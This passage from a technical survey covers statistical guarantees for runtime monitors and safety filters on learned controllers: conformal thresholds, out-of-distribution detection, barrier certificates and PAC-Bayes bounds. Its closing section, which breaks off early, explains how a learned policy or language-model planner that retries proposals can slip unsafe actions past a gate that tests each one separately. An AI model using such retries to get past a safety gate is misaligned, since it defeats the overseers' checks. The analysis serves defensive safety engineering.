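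With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and a new score is at or below it with probability 95/100. Calibration needs at least (1 − δ)/δ runs, because with fewer, k exceeds n and there is no kth smallest score. The minimum is 19 runs for δ = 0.05 and 999 for δ = 0.001. The guarantee holds even with a bad predictor, but the threshold becomes so large that the monitor may be useless.

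### An average over calibration sets

The 95 percent is an average over random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. In practice, engineers calibrate once and keep the threshold, so its actual coverage, the probability that a new score stays below it, depends on which calibration runs they collected.

For scores that vary continuously, Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the actual coverage. With n = 99 runs and δ = 0.05, it is a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5, which has a mean of 95 percent and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About one calibration set in forty gives actual coverage below 90 percent. With 999 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

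Engineers who want to bound the coverage of their own threshold can set it at a higher-ranked score. If they use the largest of the 99 scores, coverage is at least 95 percent with a confidence of 1 − 0.95⁹⁹, or 99.4 percent, by the same calculation as for a series of clean test runs. The survey also gives a simpler formula, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, but it requires more than 1,000 runs for the same result.

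### Monitoring a requirement over time

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses such thresholds to predict failures during a run. Its requirements are written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions that extend over time, such as an aircraft staying above 750 m for the next two seconds, or a car returning to the lane centre within five seconds of drifting from it. Each requirement has a robustness, a number that is positive if a trajectory satisfies the requirement. For the aircraft, this is its lowest altitude over those two seconds, minus 750 m.

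Their monitor works in three steps:

1. A neural network predicts the rest of the trajectory from the states observed so far.
2. Calibrated bounds on the prediction error define a tube of possible trajectories around the prediction.
3. The monitor computes the worst robustness within the tube and raises an alarm unless it is positive.

If the network predicts a lowest altitude of 790 m and the error bound is 25 m, the worst case is 765 m and the monitor raises no alarm. With a bound of 50 m, the worst case is 740 m and the monitor raises an alarm. The true trajectory stays within the error bound of the predicted one with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability that a run fails without an alarm is at most δ.

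A simpler version calibrates the robustness directly, without the tube. The score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, and the monitor raises an alarm unless the predicted robustness exceeds the threshold. This version is less conservative, but the tube gives more information about which part of a requirement is at risk. In both versions, one predictor works for every requirement, so engineers don't have to retrain it when a requirement changes.

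The error rate is a fraction of all runs, including those with an alarm. If the monitor raises an alarm in 90 percent of runs, half of the remaining runs could fail without exceeding the limit of 5 percent of all runs. The guarantee covers only one check, at a time fixed in advance. If the monitor checks 20 times during a run, each time with δ = 0.05, the union bound on the probability of at least one missed failure is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Engineers can avoid this by using the largest error over all 20 checks as a single score.

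### One bound per step or one for the whole trajectory

Suppose the monitor predicts 20 steps ahead and the whole trajectory must stay within a tube around the prediction with 95 percent probability. Lindemann and colleagues calibrate a separate bound for each step and apply the union bound, so each step may fail with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This requires at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration runs. With exactly 399, the bound at each step is the largest calibration error at that step, so one unusual run can widen the tube.

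The alternative is to score each run by its largest error over the 20 steps. This requires at least 19 runs, and with 399 runs the threshold is the 380th smallest score. Errors at neighbouring steps usually occur together, which makes the union bound more conservative than necessary. The single score already reflects this dependence.

A single score makes the tube equally wide at every step, although near predictions are usually more accurate than distant ones. Engineers can correct this by dividing each error by the typical error at that step, estimated from separate data, and using the largest ratio as the score. If the typical error grows from 0.1 m at the first step to 2 m at the last and the threshold on the ratio is 1.5, the tube widens from 0.15 m to 3 m.

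### An F-16 and a lane-keeping car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated F-16 performing a ground collision avoidance manoeuvre. They used 1,520 runs to train the predictor, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. The monitor predicted the altitude over the next 200 time steps, or two seconds, with δ = 0.05.

In the direct version, the overestimate of robustness stayed within the threshold in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the intended 95. In both versions, no run failed without an alarm, though a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would achieve this too. The tube was more cautious because its allowance per step was only 0.05/200 = 0.00025. Even with 5,680 calibration runs, this made the bound at each step equal to the largest error in the data.

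The second test used two neural lane-keeping controllers on a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. The first requirement was that the car stay within 2.25 m of the lane centre, and the second was that it return to within 1.25 m soon after any larger deviation. The 200 calibration runs per controller were too few for the tube, so this test used only the direct version.

| Controller and requirement | Runs within the threshold | Failures without an alarm |
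|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning, distance limit | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Imitation learning, return to centre | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Learned barrier function, distance limit | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Learned barrier function, return to centre | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The measured coverage of 92% is consistent with the theorem, because with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. For all these results, the test runs used the same simulator and conditions as the calibration runs.

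### Detecting unfamiliar images

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies conformal prediction to a perception network's inputs. The monitor scores each camera image by how much it differs from the training images. It then computes a p-value, the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its p-value is below 0.01 about 1 percent of the time.

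At 20 images per second, a monitor that raised an alarm at every p-value below 0.01 would average one false alarm every five seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine several p-values in a running product, which works like the stake in a series of fair bets against the images being familiar. In one version, the stake starts at 1 and each p-value p multiplies it by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.81 reduces the stake to 56 percent of its previous value, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by five, and ten p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by almost ten million. If the p-values are independent and the images are familiar, the expected stake stays at 1, so the probability that the stake is 1,000 or more at any given time is at most one in a thousand.

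Consecutive video frames are not independent, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the theory does not strictly apply to them. They use short windows of 5 to 20 frames and set the alarm level by experiment. The evidence for the combined monitor's false-alarm rate therefore comes from tests.

In the tests, a simulated car approached a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. Its average error was about half a metre under training conditions, but in one episode with heavier rain the error grew to almost 11 m and the car crashed. The rain exceeded the training range in 92 of 200 episodes. The best version of the monitor detected all 92 and raised no false alarm in the other 108. With 95 percent confidence, the miss rate is at most 3.2 percent and the false-alarm rate at most 2.7 percent per episode, provided that Cai and Koutsoukos did not tune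 the alarm level on the same episodes.

The average delay was 13 frames, or about 0.7 seconds, in which the car travels about 18 m. This version compresses each image into a few numbers and measures their distance from a central point, which takes 2 milliseconds. Another version reconstructs each image several times and measures the error. With 20 reconstructions it takes 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images.

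### False alarms and missed dangers

The conformal theorem limits how often the monitor flags familiar images, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses. A device that raised an alarm at random 1 percent of the time, without using the camera images, would have the same guarantee. The monitor detected all 92 episodes with heavier rain, but this is a test result for one kind of change and gives no assurance about fog or snow.

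Unfamiliar images are also not always dangerous. In one episode with no more rain than in training, the p-values stayed small for a while because the network could not reconstruct a speed-limit sign well. In another experiment, attackers' black lines on the road misled a self-driving network. The monitor detected all 105 attacks, but only 69 of them caused a crash. A network can also be wrong about familiar images. TaxiNet gave the wrong heading range for 30 percent of its test images, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have accepted most of them.

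To limit missed dangers, engineers can calibrate on recorded failures instead of normal runs. They set the alarm level so that a new failure of the same kind triggers an alarm with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this requires at least 19 recorded failures, and the guarantee covers only failures that resemble them. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates written instructions into temporal logic and uses a conformal filter for unusual instructions. It states that no procedure with finite data can detect every shifted input. The system therefore assumes that the filter detects the significant shifts, which is a weaker assumption than that no shift occurs, and engineers have to measure the remaining risk in experiments.

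### When interventions change the runs

All these guarantees assume that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, and critics object that a monitor's interventions break this assumption. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on runs that the learned controller completed alone. A new run proceeds as it would have without the monitor until the first alarm, so the guarantee still covers the decision to hand over to the fallback. The guarantee stops applying once the learned controller resumes control, because the intervention may have moved the system into a state that the calibration runs rarely or never reached. A filter that corrects commands throughout a run causes this problem from its first correction.

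*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same effect for robots whose controller learned from demonstrations. The filter changes the robot's actions and therefore the states it reaches, so the controller has to work in states that the demonstrations may not cover. Learned fallbacks have this problem too. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested filters that switch to a learned safe controller. Without a filter, 46 percent of runs broke the safety requirement. Violations did not fall steadily as switching became more cautious, although they were expected to. The paper suggests that this was because there were only 50 trials and because early switching put the safe controller in states unlike those in its training data.

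People's reactions to the controller can also change the data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that predicts a pedestrian's path. Engineers calibrate the prediction error while the car drives slowly and find that a smaller safety margin is enough. The smaller margin lets the car drive faster, but pedestrians behave differently in front of a faster car, so the margin may no longer be valid. New data from the faster car would change the margin again, which would again change how the car drives.

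*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) presents a filter for robots that interact with people. The paper acknowledges that its conformal guarantee may fail when the robot's actions shift the distribution. It also suggests that when the robot's inferences about the people are unreliable, the robot should fall back to a more conservative filter that does not use those inferences.

### Recalibrating and reweighting

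The simplest remedy is to stop changing the filter and collect new calibration runs with it switched on. The 2025 study of learned filters does this in a second phase, which verifies the complete system under deployment conditions. Every later adjustment then requires new runs. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, points out that this includes adjusting the filter with the newly calibrated bound. It also notes that a correct error bound is not enough for safety, because the command the car finally carries out must also satisfy the safety condition, even when the fallback is in control. The study therefore presents its simulated drives as observations and does not claim to have certified the closed loop.

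Engineers can sometimes reuse old data by weighting it. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) shows that, for a model that predicts the result of an action, this is valid if the intervention changes only how often each combination of state and action occurs, not what happens afterward. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to its new frequency divided by its old one. If a car coasted in 10 percent of calibration steps and coasts in 30 percent with the filter on, those steps count three times as much. Reweighting fails if the filter produces combinations that never occurred in the old data, such as full braking at high speed, because there are no examples to weight. It also fails if other drivers react to the filter in ways the recorded state does not capture.

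### Allowing for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction keeps the old calibration data and adds a margin for differences between design time and operation. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the distance between the distributions of runs in the two settings is at most ε. If this is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability, coverage falls by at most ε, as with ScenicProver's gap between simulation and reality. Engineers therefore calibrate for coverage of 1 − δ + ε to keep at least 1 − δ in operation.

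With 99 calibration runs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the threshold is the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. Coverage is 98 percent before the shift and at least 95 percent after it. If ε is 0.05 or more, no finite threshold can guarantee 95 percent coverage with any number of runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports an experiment with a shifted distribution and a target of 80 percent, in which only the robust threshold reached the target.

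Zhao and colleagues say that engineers often don't know ε exactly and can treat it as a design parameter, but the guarantee then holds only if the value they choose is large enough. The shift caused by the filter's own interventions is easier to bound. If each run were repeated with the same starting state and the same disturbances, once with the filter and once without, the two versions would differ only when the filter intervened. The probability of any event therefore changes by at most the share of runs with an intervention. If that share is at most 3 percent, ε = 0.03 is enough for this part of the shift. This bound is too loose to be useful for a filter like the one that Hamilton and colleagues tested on a docking spacecraft, which corrected 17 percent of steps even for the networks that needed the least correction and so probably intervened in most runs.

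Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound the effect of a new plan on the pedestrian's path in metres. They assume that if no command changes by more than u, the path moves by at most βu at any time, where β is a constant. If the calibrated radius around the predicted path is 1.2 m, β is 0.6 m per m/s² and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², the new radius is 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 m. The car drives the new plan many times, engineers recalibrate the radius, and the process repeats. Each plan in the sequence is then safe with the chosen probability if the first one was.

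This guarantee requires a lot of data and a strong assumption. For 95 percent coverage with 99 percent confidence, each round needs more than 900 runs. The constant β grows with the length of the plan. If a small difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 10 percent per step, it can grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The added margin may then leave the car no room to drive. For a real pedestrian, engineers would have to estimate these growth rates. The plan is fixed before each drive, so the method covers changes between drives but not a monitor that intervenes during one.

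### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the size of the shift. It raises the threshold after errors and lowers it after correct predictions. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this method to decide when a filter should switch to a learned fallback. A network estimates from camera images how safe the next state will be under the proposed command. After each step, the filter compares this estimate with a value computed from the new image. It derives a safety margin from past overestimates and switches to the fallback if the estimate minus the margin is too low.

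The margin depends on an error rate αₜ, which the filter updates after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets how fast αₜ changes, and errₜ is 1 if the overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ means a larger margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. If αₜ falls to about zero, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

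If αₜ starts at 0.2, the share of errors after T steps differs from 0.2 by at most 17/T. The share is at most 21.7 percent after 1,000 steps, but after 20 steps the bound exceeds 100 percent and doesn't restrict it. Errors can also cluster. After a long series of correct steps, αₜ is close to 1, so about 25 errors in a row can occur before the rule forces a switch, and a car can crash in far fewer steps. Huriot and colleagues therefore call the guarantee soft.

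The average also includes steps under the fallback. If the fallback is in control 42 percent of the time, errors in 20 percent of all steps could mean errors in 35 percent of the learned controller's steps. The filter counts an error when the learned safety estimate disagrees with a later value from the same network, so it counts no error if the network rates a dangerous state as safe both times.

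In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is below zero.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
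| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.2, the adaptive filter used the fallback about as often as the fixed threshold did but had only a quarter as many unsafe steps, so its switches were better timed. Both filters cut the number of goals by about 80 percent. In a simpler test with random disturbances to a car's speed and steering, the adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, a much smaller gain. The unsafe-step counts in both tests come from the learned safety function, so they don't show how often the cars hit an obstacle.

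## Learned safety certificates and the statistical bounds on them

The filter that Huriot and colleagues tested relied on a learned estimate of safety that had not been proven correct. A learned function can be used to prove safety if it satisfies the conditions of a barrier function in every state. It is then a safety certificate, a function over states whose properties, once checked, prove that the system stays safe. Engineers train neural networks as certificates when they cannot write a suitable function by hand. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys these methods and notes that the certificate can also guide the controller's training.

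### The training loss and the gaps between samples

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, train a controller and its barrier function together. With the signs reversed so that h is non-negative in safe states, as in the earlier filters, the function has to meet three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every initial state.
- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- ∇h(x) · f(x) + h(x) ≥ 0 in every state, where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes under the controller.

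The loss is the sum of the largest violations of the three conditions. If it is zero, h is a valid certificate and the controller is safe. But finding the largest violations means searching all states, which may be intractable for a large network. Jin and colleagues therefore average each condition over sampled states, and they acknowledge that a minimal loss on the samples may not mean that the true loss is zero. A minimal sample loss does not even ensure that the certificate meets the conditions at every sample, because a state that satisfies a condition with 0.5 to spare cancels out one that violates it by 0.5.

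Penalising each violation separately solves that problem, but the network can still violate a condition between two samples. Ruling this out requires a limit on how fast the condition's value can change. If the value is at least c at every sample and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it stays positive at any point less than c/L from a sample. A grid fine enough to put every point within that distance therefore proves that the condition holds throughout the region it covers. If L is 100 times c, the grid needs about 100 samples for one state variable between 0 and 1, but about a trillion for six such variables.

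Some training methods do not use samples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves the certificate. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) has a similar theorem for monotone networks, whose output moves in only one direction as an input grows. Calculations with sets of states need the equations of motion, so engineers who have only recorded runs of a system need a statistical bound instead.

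### Counting the certificates that training could have chosen

Suppose a trained certificate satisfies its conditions along all n recorded runs. Its violation rate is the probability that the conditions fail somewhere along a new run. The formula for clean test runs does not apply, because the certificate was trained to fit the recorded runs.

Statistical learning theory corrects for this by counting the certificates that training could have chosen. Let H be the set of candidates and |H| their number. A candidate with a violation rate above ε fits all n runs with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such candidate fits all the runs is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

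violation rate ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

A network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^320,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 221,800. To show that the violation rate is at most 1 percent with δ = 10⁻⁶, engineers need about 22 million runs. If they instead test the finished certificate on fresh runs, |H| is 1 and they need only about 1,400 runs without a violation. The bound is more useful for a short list of candidate certificates. Engineers who train 100 certificates and pick any that passes every fresh test need about 1,840 runs.

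*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu et al., 2020) proves a bound for certificates with continuous parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters and n is the number of training runs. It requires that the system stay in a bounded region and that the certificate satisfy its conditions with a margin on the training runs.

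One experiment used fresh tests to measure the violation rate of a Lyapunov function trained for a simulated four-legged robot recovering from a push. With 50,000 runs for training and another 10,000 for testing, the median upper bound on that rate was 1.11 percent at 99 percent confidence. Setting aside a tenth of the 50,000 runs for testing instead gave a median bound of 1.99 percent. A test of 10,000 runs with no violations would have given a bound of 0.05 percent, so most of the 1.11 percent reflects real violations. A violation means the function failed to decrease as required at some step, and the robot may still have recovered.

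### The scenario approach

Much less data is enough if the design problem is convex. For example, engineers can write h as a weighted sum of d fixed functions and let an optimiser choose the weights. For a given controller, the barrier conditions are linear in the weights, so each sample adds linear constraints. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) states the standard theorem for convex problems that have a unique optimal solution. The solution violates the constraint from a new sample with probability at most ε, at confidence 1 − β, if the number of samples satisfies

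N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 samples. The number of weights matters because at most d of the sampled constraints determine the optimum of such a problem, and removing any of the others leaves the solution unchanged.

*On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) gives a sharper condition, which requires the smallest N for which

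Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

For the same values, about 3,260 samples are enough. With d = 1 the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the formula for clean test runs, and 1,375 samples are enough. The other nine weights require about 1,900 more samples, but the same data can be used both to choose the certificate and to support its bound. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the simpler formula to a controller that plans from recorded data. *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) uses a scenario programme to certify that an unknown heating system keeps a room within a comfortable temperature range for a finite time.

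Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the number of parameters no longer limits how many sampled runs determine the result. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) count these runs after training by finding a compression set, a subset of the runs from which the same algorithm would have produced the same network. The bound on the violation rate rises with the size of this set and reaches 100 percent when the set includes every run.

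Their algorithm builds the compression set during training. It normally follows the gradient for the worst run in the set. It adds another run only if that run's loss is at least as large as the worst run's and its gradient points in a conflicting direction. If the final loss is too high, a second procedure moves the runs in the set out of the training data and trains again. This can lower the loss, but the removed runs still count towards the compression set, so the bound gets worse.

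The certificate covers a run of T steps. For safety, its value V must be at most zero in the initial states and positive in the unsafe ones, and it may rise only slowly from step to step. For example, if T is 100 and V is at least 1 in every unsafe state, V must rise by less than 0.01 per step, which keeps it below 1 for the whole run. Any run that meets these conditions is safe, so the bound on the certificate's violation rate also applies to the share of unsafe runs.

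Rickard and colleagues point out that engineers could also check directly whether each recorded run was safe. This check gives the same kind of bound without a certificate. If the runs are fresh, it is the ordinary clean-run test. A certificate is worth the extra work if a filter or monitor will use it during operation.

### PAC-Bayes control

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, bound the failure rate of a learned controller directly. Before seeing any data, engineers choose a probability distribution P₀ over controllers, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution P, from which the robot draws its controller. Let C_S be the average cost of these controllers in N training environments, and C their average cost over all environments from the same source. If every cost lies between 0 and 1, then with confidence 1 − δ,

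C ≤ C_S + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution over controllers from the prior. If 50 controllers are equally likely under the prior, choosing one of them gives a KL divergence of ln 50, or about 3.9, which equals the ln|H| term in the finite-class bound. A mixture of several controllers gives a smaller divergence. For a neural network, the distribution is over its weights, so a large network can still have a useful bound if training keeps that distribution close to the prior.

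Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot that drives at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders. The robot measures distances along 20 rays and turns away from nearby obstacles. The 50 controllers differ in how they weight those distances. A run scores 1 if the robot hits something within five seconds and 0 otherwise. The table compares a slightly tighter version of the bound, at 99 percent confidence, with the collision rate in 100,000 new environments.

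| Training environments | Bound on collisions | Measured collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

With 100 environments, the bound is twice the measured collision rate. Testing a finished controller on 100 fresh environments would hardly give a tighter bound, since nine collisions would support a bound of about 18 percent at the same confidence. Here the same 100 environments were also used to choose the controller. More data tightened the bound but barely changed the collision rate, because even the best of these simple controllers crash about once in twelve runs.

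The gap between the bound and the measured collision rate was wider with continuous parameters. A version of the controller with ten adjustable weights, trained in 100 environments, had a bound of 22.4 percent and a measured rate of 7.5 percent. A neural network that chose how a robot arm should grasp objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6 percent and succeeded on 82.0 percent of 1,000 new objects. A drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 percent completed 18 of 20 real flights. Two failures in 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the flights neither confirm nor contradict the guarantee. The theorem covers only environments like the simulated ones used in training.

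The bound also applies to the average over controllers drawn from P, so a particular controller may do worse. Majumdar and colleagues leave bounds for single, fixed controllers to future work. They give a version for distribution shift, which assumes a limit on the divergence between training and operating conditions. With 5,000 training environments and somewhat larger obstacles in operation, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 percent, and the robot achieved 91.8 percent.

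### A small share of bad states

The meaning of these bounds depends on what the engineers sampled. Rickard and colleagues sample whole runs, but other methods sample single states and bound the share of states in which a certificate's conditions fail. A system can spend much more than 1 percent of its time in 1 percent of its states. Suppose a robot works in a 100-square-metre room, and the conditions fail only in the square metre in front of the door. That is 1 percent of the room, but every run that leaves the room passes through it.

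A safety filter can make this more likely. A controller that repeatedly proposes actions the filter has to correct keeps the system near the boundary of the safe set, where h is close to zero. If the states near the boundary make up 1 percent of all states, a certificate could be wrong at every one of them, where the filter relies on it, and still satisfy a 1 percent bound.

Boffi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion by assuming that trajectories that start close together stay close together. If a share ε of the starting states is bad, the bad states cannot fill a ball that holds a larger share, so every bad state lies within some distance r of a good one, except near the edge of the region. If there are p state variables and the starting states fill a ball of radius 1, r is ε^(1/p). If 1 percent of the starting states are bad, r is 0.1 with two variables but 0.46 with six, which is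 almost half the radius of the region.

They use these good neighbours to prove that a learned Lyapunov function decreases everywhere except near the resting point and the edge. With k parameters and p state variables, the number of runs needed to shrink the exception around the resting point to radius ζ is proportional to k/ζ^(2p). For ζ = 0.1 and ignoring constants, this is 10,000 runs per parameter with two state variables and a trillion with six. Boffi and colleagues say that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable without further assumptions about the system.

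### Verifying the certificate along the way

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify a certificate during operation, and only in the region the system might be about to enter. It doesn't matter how small a bad region is if the monitor checks every state within reach. The monitor needs a model of the system and limits on the commands, but no access to the controller. For a certificate made of ReLU units, it works as follows at each step:

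1. It computes a cone that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon under any allowed commands.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the system continues.
3. Otherwise the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where h = 0. The on-off pattern of the units at that point defines a piece of the state space on which the network is linear.
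4. It checks the barrier conditions on this piece by solving linear inequalities. It then checks neighbouring pieces, whose patterns differ in one unit, as far as the cone extends.
5. If any check fails, the monitor raises a warning and a fail-safe controller can take over.

The checks also have to finish in time. If the monitor observes the state every Δ seconds and the fail-safe controller needs τ seconds, each check must take less than Δ seconds and cover the next 2Δ + τ seconds. With Δ = 0.1 s and τ = 2 s, a check that starts at 5.0 s covers the time up to 7.2 s. Its result arrives by 5.1 s, and the monitor relies on it until the next result arrives, by 5.2 s, which leaves at least 2 s of verified time for the fail-safe controller.

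Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 s. They first ran a conventional verifier on four certificates, then monitored each in 323 runs from random starting states. The table shows how many runs triggered a warning at each horizon.

| Certificate | Conventional verification | 40 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps | 160 steps | 200 steps |
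|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | no answer in 2 hours | 5 | 26 | 63 | 113 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 31 | 68 | 124 | 181 |

The monitor found violations in the third certificate, for which the verifier had returned no result after two hours. At short horizons, it also let most runs continue even when the certificate was invalid, because the satellite could not reach the regions where it failed. Longer horizons produce more warnings partly because the cone of reachable states grows. The cone includes states that the satellite could reach only under commands the controller may never give, so a warning doesn't mean that a violation would have occurred.

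Some of the counts are unreliable. For the eight-layer certificate, the published numbers of runs with and without a warning add up to 323 only at 40 steps; at 200 steps they add up to 306. Henzinger and colleagues write that they found no violations at short horizons, but their table lists five at 40 steps for each of the two larger certificates.

The theorem requires every check to finish within the 100 milliseconds available, but the paper reports only average times. These were at most about 10 milliseconds in the table and less than 16 in all the experiments. Checks take longest when the cone crosses many pieces of the boundary, which is also when a late warning is most dangerous.

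The paper also does not explain how the linear check handles the controller's command, which appears in the barrier condition but is not available to the monitor in advance. If the check shows only that some allowed command satisfies the condition, a filter could use such a command to keep the satellite safe, but the black-box controller might issue one that does not satisfy it. A guarantee for the unfiltered controller would require the condition to hold for every command it might issue.

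### Joining the certificates of many subsystems

Certificates become harder to train and verify as the number of state variables grows. Instead of finding one certificate for the whole system, engineers can find a smaller one for each subsystem and combine them. *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Lavaei and Zamani, 2021) does this for systems with known equations. Each subsystem has a sub-barrier certificate that accounts for the influence of its neighbours, and a small-gain condition limits how strongly the subsystems affect one another.

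The subsystems' individual certificates combine into one for the whole network if they meet the small-gain condition, which requires the product of the gains around every loop to be less than 1. Suppose two subsystems influence each other, with gains of 0.8 in one direction and 0.9 in the other. A disturbance that passes through both returns at 72 percent of its original size and dies out. With gains of 1.5 and 0.9, it returns at 135 percent and grows.

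*From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) learns sub-barrier certificates and local controllers from noisy recordings of each subsystem, then joins them with a small-gain condition. Its guarantee has no time limit but covers only polynomial systems. *From Data to Control* (2024) uses a related condition based on dissipativity, which limits how much each subsystem can pass to the others. The computation grows only linearly with the number of subsystems.

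Other methods provide less assurance or need more information. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) trains neural certificates on finite samples without verifying them, and describes them in its conclusion as only candidates. According to *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), earlier data-driven methods either lack formal guarantees or need bounds on how fast functions can change, which are hard to estimate. Its own method avoids both problems for networks of monotone subsystems, even if the network as a whole is not monotone.

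If each certificate has only a statistical bound, the risk of a wrong bound adds up across subsystems. With β = 10⁻⁶ for each of 1,000 subsystems, all the bounds are correct with at least 99.9 percent confidence. In the scenario example with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, restoring the original confidence only raises the number of samples per subsystem from 4,764 to 6,145. Identical subsystems can avoid this increase by sharing one certificate and one set of data.

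The violation rates are a much bigger problem, because they add up as in ScenicProver's composition rule. To keep the total violation rate for 1,000 certificates at 1 percent, each must have a rate of at most 0.001 percent, which takes about 6.1 million samples per subsystem. Sharing a certificate among subsystems doesn't reduce the total, because each subsystem can enter the region where the certificate fails at a different time.

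The samples also have to come from subsystems that are influenced by their neighbours as they would be in the complete network. A certificate tested with neighbours that barely affect the subsystem may fail much more often once they start disturbing it. The small-gain theorem requires each subsystem's conditions to hold in every state the theorem covers, so certificates that hold in 99 percent of states do not satisfy its premises. In the other 1 percent, a subsystem can disturb its neighbours by more than their certificates allow, which may push them into states where their own certificates fail.

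## When the controller may retry: a gate that holds for any source of proposals

In this section, a gate is any monitor or filter that decides which proposals reach the machine. Most of the gates discussed so far judge one proposal per decision, but learned policies and language-model planners often generate several candidates, or propose again after a refusal, until one is accepted. In a September 2026 draft, Wan and colleagues show that such retries can defeat a gate that tests each proposal separately, and they work out what a gate must guarantee instead.

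### Ten tries at a 5 percent test

An action counts as safe in this setting if it breaks no requirement and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. Suppose a gate wrongly admits an unsafe action with probability α = 0.05. In Wan and colleagues' example, every available action is unsafe, and the gate checks each one with a separate noisy measurement. A drone might face this situation if it has to land and every site within range is too rough. If the measurement errors are independent, the probability that the gate admits at least one unsafe action in k tries is

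1 − (1 − α)^k.

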